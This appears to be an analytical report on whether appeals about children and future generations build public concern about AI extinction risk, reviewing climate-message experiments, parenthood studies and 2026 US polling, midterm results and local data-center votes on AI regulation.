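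People can easily be generous with a prize they probably won't win, and the control group had no writing task, so the effort of writing could have affected the result. Zaval and colleagues also found in follow-up experiments that thinking about one's legacy may change behavior only when people feel some control over the outcome. Few people feel they have such control over extinction. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, Americans had little confidence that ordinary citizens could do much about it.

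According to Grist's *Is legacy the key to climate action*, Zaval and Markowitz want people to think about how they will be remembered, rather than about themselves or their children. This idea is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to remember anyone. A campaigner could still ask people whether they want to belong to the generation that let humanity die out, but Zaval and colleagues didn't test an appeal like that.

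### "Later is too late"

The strongest evidence that such appeals work comes from the Potential Energy Coalition, a nonprofit that applies marketing methods to climate campaigns. In the summer of 2023 it surveyed 57,968 people in 23 countries, according to the Institute for Public Relations. It showed people one of several messages, or none, at random, then asked how much they supported government action on climate change. The most successful message was that "later is too late" because delay puts our children's futures at risk.

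Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* gives the rise in the share of people who chose the strongest level of support, compared with people who saw no message:

| Message | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Urgency for the next generation | 11 points |
| Making polluters pay | 7 points |
| Progress on climate so far | 3 points |

The message about the next generation won in all 23 countries, which would be very unlikely if the three messages were equally good. National Observer's *One meme rule them all* (2024) reports that protecting the planet for the next generation was also 12 times more popular than creating jobs when people chose among reasons for acting.

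Eleven points sounds like far more than the 2.6 that Vlasceanu and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose that 11 in every 100 people moved from 4 to 5 on the five-point scale and nobody else changed. As a share of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, the average would rise by:

0.11 × 1 / 4 = 0.0275, or about 2.8%

The two effects could therefore be about the same size. The rise could also have come mostly from people who already agreed. Vattenfall's *The messages that make people want action on climate change* reports that 78% of people across the 23 countries already thought it essential for their government to do whatever it takes. Reminding people of their children may have turned mild supporters into strong ones, which is easier than persuading someone that a danger exists.

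The winning message also combined an appeal to children with urgency. "Later is too late" might have done well without mentioning children, but the published comparison includes no version that leaves them out.

A follow-up by the same organization makes the evidence less clear. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which funded the work, reports that it covered six rich countries from September to December 2025 and included a trial of 11 messages among about 41,100 people. Messages about the direct effects of global warming and about health were generally the strongest. None of the 11 was mainly about duty to the next generation, although one about protecting nature mentioned it. In a separate test, people chose between a message for climate action and a warning that such action would raise families' bills. In Canada, they chose "Protect What You Love for Future Generations" over the warning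 62% of the time, the best result for any message in any of the six countries.

Potential Energy Coalition's *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026), which draws on this research, recommends describing costs that people feel now instead of moralizing. This advice is closer to Trippenbach and colleagues' view than the 2023 results were. But the climate results aren't enough to decide which messages to use about AI. Jobs were among the weakest subjects for climate messages and the strongest for AI, probably because climate campaigners promise new jobs while AI threatens the ones people have.

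### Whether parents care more

If love for one's children were a strong reason to protect the distant future, people should become more concerned about the environment when they have a child. Researchers call this the *legacy hypothesis*. A better way to test it is to follow the same people for years and see what changes after a birth. Comparing parents with childless people is a poor test because the two groups also differ in age, income and much else.

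Thomas, Fisher and colleagues (2017) tested the legacy hypothesis in *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour*, using a representative survey of 18,176 people in Britain. After having a new child, people did a few environmentally friendly things slightly less often. The wish to live more sustainably increased slightly, but only among parents who were already very concerned about the environment, and only after their first child. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the results don't support the hypothesis.

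Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern*, used seven years of a national survey in New Zealand to compare people's views before and after the birth of a child. They too found little support for the idea that becoming a parent makes people more concerned about the environment.

These studies make it doubtful that parents already have a concern about the distant future that campaigners can appeal to. New parents are short of sleep and money, and they are more likely to worry about immediate dangers, such as a fall down the stairs, than about the climate in 2060. The studies don't show that messages about children fail, because someone can love a child enormously without connecting that love to a public issue until a campaigner makes the connection.

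The children theme also appealed to people without children, who ranked it second in the AI message test, the same place it took overall. Americans aged 65 and over with adult children were among those most drawn to it, which Trippenbach and colleagues take as a sign that people of grandparent age are especially concerned about AI's social consequences. Women favored it more than men did. A campaign aimed only at parents of young children would miss many of the people this theme appeals to.

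### Which children the AI messages are about

The children theme in the message test seems to be about harm that AI does to children now. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss children together with relationships, and most of their evidence is about chatbots. In their June 2025 survey, 52% of parents worried that their child would become friends with an AI, and 69% that their child would have a romantic relationship with one. People in focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, two American teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots.

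All three messages on the theme did about equally well, so its success didn't depend on the wording of any one message. But the messages may have made people think of Setzer and Raine, and so of dangerous chatbots, which a parent can deal with by taking away the phone. In that case, the messages' success shows little about how people would respond to the claim that AI may kill their own children along with everyone else.

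The script for Engagious's August 2026 focus groups also presented harm to children as a current problem. It began with such problems, then moved to the Hugging Face incident and finally to catastrophe. Participants hadn't been much impressed by the claim that AI makes people dumber, because they didn't think it was happening to them. They were much more worried about AI's effect on children's education and development, and they didn't believe the promise that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor".

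Engagious expected that agreeing with people about today's problems would earn enough trust to introduce the larger danger, but conservatives found catastrophe plausible only once the script included the Hugging Face incident. This is weak evidence that worrying about a child's chatbot doesn't lead people to worry about extinction unless they have another reason to believe it could happen.

The best-known appeal that connects a child with extinction is in Yudkowsky's *Time* article of March 2023. He quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had just lost a baby tooth, and described the grief of seeing this and thinking "she's not going to get a chance to grow up". He also wrote that if AI development continued, everyone would die, including children "who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong".

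In the Existential Risk Observatory's test of articles and videos, this article raised readers' estimates of the chance of extinction more than any other item. But we can't attribute the increase to the passage about Nina, because the article also contained a technical argument and a proposal to bomb data centers that defied an international ban. Measuring the passage's effect would require showing one group the article with it and another group the article without it.

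None of the AI experiments described so far makes that comparison or tests any other extinction message with and without children in it. That is a large gap, because this is the only appeal to children that describes extinction itself. It might combine the emotional pull of children with the subject that extinction campaigners want to discuss. But Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of other extinction messages to people turning away from thoughts of death. This appeal might fail for the same reason, and the thought of a child's death could make people turn away faster.

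### Everyone you know, or everyone who might ever live

In 2022, people who wanted to prevent extinction disagreed about whether to mention future generations. Many belonged to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of them had become interested in extinction through *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that longtermism was unnecessary because anyone who believes there is at least a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in their lifetime already has enough reason to act.

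The writer Scott Alexander made much the same point in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He thought that the danger from AI was mainly to "you and everyone you know", rather than to one's distant descendants or even one's children. He suggested that talking about people in the distant future made an urgent danger sound like a philosophical hobby.

Simple arithmetic supports them. About 15 in every 100,000 American children aged 5 to 14 die each year, from all causes, which comes to roughly 0.15% over ten years. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, the added danger to a child would be:

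1% / 0.15% ≈ 7

At a 1% risk, AI would be about seven times as likely to kill the child as all diseases, accidents and crimes combined. A parent who accepted that figure wouldn't need a moral theory about future generations to want action.

But the argument depends on that 1%. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, AI would add less than a hundredth to the danger the child already faces, and a parent would do more for the child's safety by checking the car seat. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives could still give priority to preventing extinction. So the far future matters most to the argument when the probability is very small, which is also when it starts to resemble Pascal's mugging.

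Alexander and Nanda did not test their argument about persuasion, and people do seem to care about future generations to some extent. Coleman and colleagues asked people why extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were that it would fail our duty to protect future generations, that all human progress would be lost, and that the people dying would feel pain. Schubert and colleagues found that most people ignore the lost future unless someone mentions it. The two results are consistent if people accept the duty when they see it on a list but rarely think of it themselves.

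The phrase "future generations" is also ambiguous. The World Guardians, one of the groups Trippenbach and colleagues hope to mobilize, worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. That is a concern about people who will exist and may suffer, whereas after extinction there would be no future generations.

The main reason not to apply the climate results directly to AI is that climate messages appeal to a duty to people who will be alive. A climate campaigner can ask someone to write a letter to a child who will open it in 2050 on a hotter planet, but if AI had killed everyone by then, nobody would be there to open it. Most people feel a duty to those who will be alive, but the climate experiments don't show whether they also feel a duty to bring about lives that would otherwise never happen.

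### Whether it is fair to use children

A picture of a child is equally moving whether the danger is real or invented. It reminds parents what they could lose without showing how likely the loss is, and a frightened parent may not stop to ask. Critics can therefore call these appeals manipulative even when everything in them is true.

Trippenbach and colleagues leave themselves open to this charge. They explain that vivid stories like Adam Raine's lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, yet they recommend using these stories to raise AI's profile "regardless of how common they may be". They would therefore be knowingly taking advantage of a mistake. The best reply is that a death can justify a rule without being typical. Accident investigators, for example, study a single plane crash in detail without implying that crashes are common.

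That reply works for a law on chatbots, but less well if the campaigner's real aim is to prevent extinction, because parents who join a campaign to protect teenagers may not know they are also supporting that aim. Soares thinks people can tell when a speaker doesn't care about an argument. Campaigners can avoid the problem by saying that they also worry about larger dangers and that the same audits would help with both.

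The letters that Powdthavee and colleagues used raise a different worry, because an AI invented what a real child would think in 2050 and signed the child's name. The parents had agreed to take part in a study and typed in the details themselves, but a political campaign could buy such details and use them without asking. Powdthavee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether readers trusted the letters or felt uncomfortable with them.

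The case for mentioning children is that leaving them out can mislead too. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that phrases like "the end of the world" make people forget that their own families would die. If so, a parent who hears only about "extinction-level risk" hasn't fully understood the claim. Doctors likewise tell parents that meningitis can kill a child, and parents would be angry if doctors didn't.

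Good doctors also say how likely a bad outcome is, and campaigners should do the same. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can honestly tell a father that there is a 5% chance his daughter won't grow up. Telling him that she won't is dishonest unless the speaker is almost certain of it, as Yudkowsky is. Mentioning the daughter should make the father care more about the risk, but it shouldn't make him think the risk is higher. If an experiment found that readers thought extinction more likely when a message mentioned children than when the same message didn't, that would be good evidence that the appeal misleads.

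Children may also hear messages meant for their parents. Fear appeals tend to work better when people can do something about the threat, and an eight-year-old can do almost nothing about superintelligence. Lessons about fires and strangers, which campaigners sometimes cite as precedents, come with instructions a child can follow. Teenagers are a harder case because many will come across the claim that AI could cause human extinction online, whatever campaigners do. An adult who explains how uncertain the claim is may reassure them more than one who avoids the subject. Whether younger children see a message depends largely on where it appears. They would have been less likely to see Spock's advertisement in the *New York Times* than the television advertisement showing a girl with a daisy.

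## Whether concern becomes support for policy and political action

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 18% (91% − 73%) therefore wanted guardrails without expressing that concern, and many of the other supporters may also have wanted them for reasons other than survival.

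"Guardrails" could mean anything from an age limit on chatbots to a ban on superintelligence, so people who say they want them commit to very little. Pollsters can learn more by naming a specific measure, describing its downsides and offering alternatives.

### Naming a price

When Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% supported the requirement and 9% opposed it.

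But slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly, and few do. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Many of the people Quinnipiac surveyed probably saw the slowdown as another reason to say yes.

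Falling behind China is a more serious drawback of slowing down, and it is President Trump's main argument against doing so. When a Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose, eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The wording made caution easy to choose because it left out the possible consequences of falling behind, such as a weaker military.

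The Associated Press poll suggests that competition with China matters less to people than some other goals for AI policy. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, though respondents could have rated every goal this highly.

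None of these questions mentioned medicines or income that people might lose. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which may be why its September poll found that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Australians in Noetel's survey had to consider such a loss, and half still chose caution.

### A pause, or something milder

Most voters seemed to like Sanders and Casar's bill, which would do more than slow AI down. The polling firm Data for Progress described the bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Both Data for Progress and the bill's sponsors are progressive. Common Dreams doesn't give the full question or say who paid for the poll.

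Three weeks later, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, an option similar to the temporary pause in the bill. Another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

The two results are compatible because Data for Progress offered only the bill or nothing, and a person whose first choice is a slowdown can still prefer a pause to leaving things as they are. The four-option question is more useful to legislators deciding what to put in a bill, and it suggests that a slowdown is the more popular aim. The 68% is more relevant once a bill reaches a final vote, when the choice is yes or no.

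The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, found that support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered standards as an alternative. Only 6% wanted to allow data centers with no AI rules, so most of the drop came from people who preferred standards to a ban.

Several of the polls come from organizations with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful AI systems, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. In its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

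| Measure | Who asked | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% |
| Slowing down or stopping, from four options | Quinnipiac University Poll | 77% |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute | 73% |
| Sanders and Casar's pause and ban | Data for Progress | 68% |
| Immediate pause until there is proof of safety | Future of Life Institute | 64% |
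| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, from four options | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% |

Quinnipiac has no obvious interest in the result, and it found about as much support for slower development as the Future of Life Institute did. The campaigners therefore don't seem to have created the majority for caution by how they polled. Support for a complete stop varies most, and it depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a milder option.

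Smaller changes in wording have had smaller effects. In April 2023, YouGov asked about the open letter in three ways and found 58–61% in favor of a pause. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral version, which mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed with the letter. It also described the signers as "some" technology leaders, while one of YouGov's versions gave the number as more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favor and 25% opposed.

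Nearly identical questions can also produce different answers. Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A Monmouth University poll with very similar wording had found 55% three months earlier. Public opinion may have moved as ChatGPT became famous, or the samples may have differed. Rethink Priorities also worried about "pseudo-opinions", which people make up when a pollster asks about something they have never considered. A voter who first hears of a bill from a pollster may well stop supporting it after hearing one good argument against it.

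### Whether fear of extinction is the reason

Most of this support predates the warnings of September 2026. Data for Progress published its poll the day after Coxon's post, so most of the 68% had probably answered before they could have heard of him. For over three years, about half of Americans or more had already been telling pollsters they would support some kind of pause.

In April 2023, few of them expected extinction. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, while 51% supported a pause. Even if everyone in the smaller group supported it, the share who supported a pause without thinking extinction moderately likely was at least:

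51% − 22% = 29%

That is more than half of the supporters. Some of them may still have had extinction in mind, because someone who puts the chance at 2% wouldn't call it moderately likely but could reasonably think that risk justifies a pause.

People who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause. They tended to favor a federal regulator too, but that link wasn't robust. Fear of extinction may matter more for drastic measures, since a person can want an agency to check AI for bias or fraud without thinking anyone will die. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both measures.

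Engagious's focus groups also suggest that people don't need to fear extinction to support safety rules, because participants backed the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners who only want support for such rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

The best evidence on the other side is a Future of Life Institute survey in which people rated reasons for not developing advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. But the institute supplied the reasons, and the survey was about AI that matches or exceeds human experts. People thinking about today's chatbots might have rated other reasons higher.

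Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to examine what explains support for AI regulation. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about AI. The second finding counts against the idea that support comes from ignorance. Political ideology made no clear difference.

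Trust in technology companies made no significant difference either, which is surprising given that 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust could still increase support for regulation a good deal, because Lundgren and Tallberg's model compares people who see the same amount of risk in AI. If distrust makes people think AI is risky, and this makes them want regulation, the model would attribute the effect to perceived risk and none of it to distrust.

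Politics did seem to matter in Germany. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The second finding is almost circular, since someone who says the rules aren't strict enough has practically said they want more rules.

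All these results are correlations. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. People chose safety-first proposals more often in every country, although the difference in China narrowly missed statistical significance.

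This is good evidence that people care what AI rules are for. It can't show how fear of extinction affects support for those rules, because the experiment varied the proposals and not the danger, and it was about AI in workplaces, policing and war. To measure that effect, researchers would have to warn some people about extinction, warn others about jobs and give a third group no warning, then ask all of them about the same proposals.

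Surveys should ask about more than one policy, because a warning might change which policy people prefer. The "Doomsday" packet that Hou and colleagues tested made readers less confident in safety testing. Someone who loses confidence in tests might stop supporting a law that requires them and start supporting a ban. A survey that asked only about regulation in general would not detect that change.

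The effect of one message in such an experiment would probably be small compared with the existing differences between people. In AIPI's study, concern was lowest among voters aged 18 to 34, at 41%, and highest among those aged 65 and over, at 73%, a gap of 32 points. The best climate messages moved attitudes by 1 to 4 points.

### Few voters put AI first

A politician can safely ignore a popular measure if nobody votes on it. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first real test of whether Americans vote on AI, and how many did so depends on the question:

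| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote (New York Times/Siena, October) | under 0.5% |
| The same question in battleground states | under 1% |
| Said AI was what drove their vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% |
| Picked AI as the most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 3% |
| Picked AI data centers as the country's most important issue (NBC News, October) | 3% |
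| Called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (NBC News exit poll) | 56% |

The New York Times and Reuters figures are from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the Cygnal figure is from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) gives the first NBC figure and reports that a majority called data centers a crucial or major factor. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts that majority at 56%.

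The first five questions understate AI's influence because they allow only one answer, which leaves out a voter who cares most about prices and second most about AI. Reason argues that anger about data centers is partly anger about electricity prices, so some people who named the cost of living may have had data centers in mind. The exit poll let people call any number of things a major factor. It probably overstates AI's influence, because a lifelong Democrat may call data centers a major factor even if they would have voted Democratic anyway.

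The wording of the exit poll also matters. Reason says it asked about "AI data centers", while Gage says it asked about "AI and data centers". The first version is mostly about buildings, but a voter who feared extinction could easily have said yes to the second.

Only a small share of voters in the battleground poll named AI, but Hashim and colleagues note that more named it than crime, guns or racism, even though it had affected almost nobody's vote two years earlier. They cite Brad Carson, who leads a network of political groups that favor AI safety and argues that campaigns win by combining small groups of voters who care intensely about something. Abortion and gun safety have decided elections even though they have never been among most voters' top five issues.

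Carson's argument works if those voters switch candidates. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if 1% of voters switch, the margin changes by 2 points, which is enough to decide a close race. If they would have voted for the same candidate anyway, their concern about AI doesn't affect the margin.

### What people voted on

On November 3, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. A general habit of voting yes or no can't explain these results. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other developments.

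Opposition to data centers is the strongest evidence that Americans' concern about AI can turn into action, because opponents did more than answer a survey. But their concern was mostly about things other than extinction. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, described in Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*, 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community. The reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

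The local votes also don't represent the whole country, because communities hold them when somebody wants to build a data center nearby or residents are already angry about one. Still, the opposition was broad. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that big majorities of voters in its exit polls opposed data centers in their own communities. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in Newsweek's webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike on the measures. He thought the complaints about bills and water were reasonable, but that a wider unease about AI also affected how people saw the data centers.

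That unease may include some fear of extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Younger union members in Michigan told him they were afraid of going into debt to learn a trade that AI would then take over. A person who feels this way might say they are worried whether a pollster asks about extinction, jobs or data centers, which would make it hard for any poll to separate those concerns.

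It is harder to tell whether AI as a campaign issue helped anyone win office. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to Democrats who took a hard line on data centers and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were "AI boosters" on the magazine's own scale.

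The second figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were, we would expect about 12 boosters among any 15 of them:

0.80 × 15 = 12

Democrats also won almost everywhere in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Reason reports that those who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. One explanation it offers is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Texas governor Greg Abbott, for example, had become more skeptical of them before he lost. Campaigns that were already struggling may also have been more willing to try a new issue.

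Polls differ on whether either party had an advantage. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point lead on AI data centers among battleground voters. The campaign group Climate Power publicized the result. In the Associated Press poll a month earlier, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Voters can trust a party more on power bills than on AI in general, and Climate Power had an interest in publicizing a result that linked the two subjects it campaigns on.

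Political spending is an even poorer guide to what the public wants. Gage reports that groups favoring AI safety or populist limits on AI companies spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from groups that wanted fewer rules. Two of the populist groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost, while Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that the industry's groups struggled to turn spending into victories. But a group can have a perfect record because it opposed candidates who were likely to lose anyway. A few rich donors can also supply most of the money. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the largest industry network.

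### Extinction on the campaign trail

A few candidates did raise the most extreme dangers. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for the House in Michigan, said after Coxon's resignation that even a 5% chance of a bioweapon, authoritarians entrenching their power or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great a risk. Most people could survive any of these disasters. Lawrence wanted to pause both AI development and data center construction. Voters' fears about data centers had helped him win his party's nomination the month before.

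In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee recommended messages that mentioned AI or data centers, focusing on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data center developers. Annie Andrews, who beat Senator Darlene Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran advertisements accusing her of caring more about a data center than about the cost of living. Most party strategists chose subjects other than extinction. They can be wrong, but they had good reason to pick whatever they thought would win votes.

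Jobs were a more personal worry than extinction, but they were also hard to campaign on because, as Mamo admitted, nobody had a strong set of policies to offer. He mentioned training and rules on layoffs, and thought it would be difficult even to establish when AI was responsible for a lost job. A data center is much easier to oppose because it is in a specific place and a local council can refuse it permission.

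Children got less attention in the discussion of the results. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told the same webinar that he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but thought there wasn't time to regulate AI issue by issue. He wanted a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release. Soares makes a similar objection to starting with smaller dangers, though he wants a ban.

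### Laws that voters didn't ask for

Voters can change AI policy without having AI in mind. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI hadn't decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But he judged that Democratic gains had made strong AI laws much more likely, because Democrats had called AI a priority and would need fewer Republican votes to pass them. Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

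If that happens, the public will have played an indirect part. Trippenbach and colleagues expected the industry to benefit from voters' lack of interest in AI, but the industry's critics may now benefit instead, because the officials have changed. That lack of interest also makes any such law less secure, since voters who didn't demand it may not notice if a later Congress weakens it.

Officials may also have different priorities from the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation by a smaller margin than everyone else. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to that group.

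The local votes could also slow AI down by accident. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Developers need that capacity to train larger models, so people who voted to protect their water supply may have delayed the systems that Soares fears. But a company can build in another county or country, and a local ban doesn't make the next model safer.

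Cygnal's post-election poll shows that voters have given Congress little direction on AI. Respondents named AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Congress could respond by requiring outside experts to test every powerful model before its release, or by making data centers pay for their own electricity. The second policy would address the most common complaint about data centers but would not reduce the risk of extinction.
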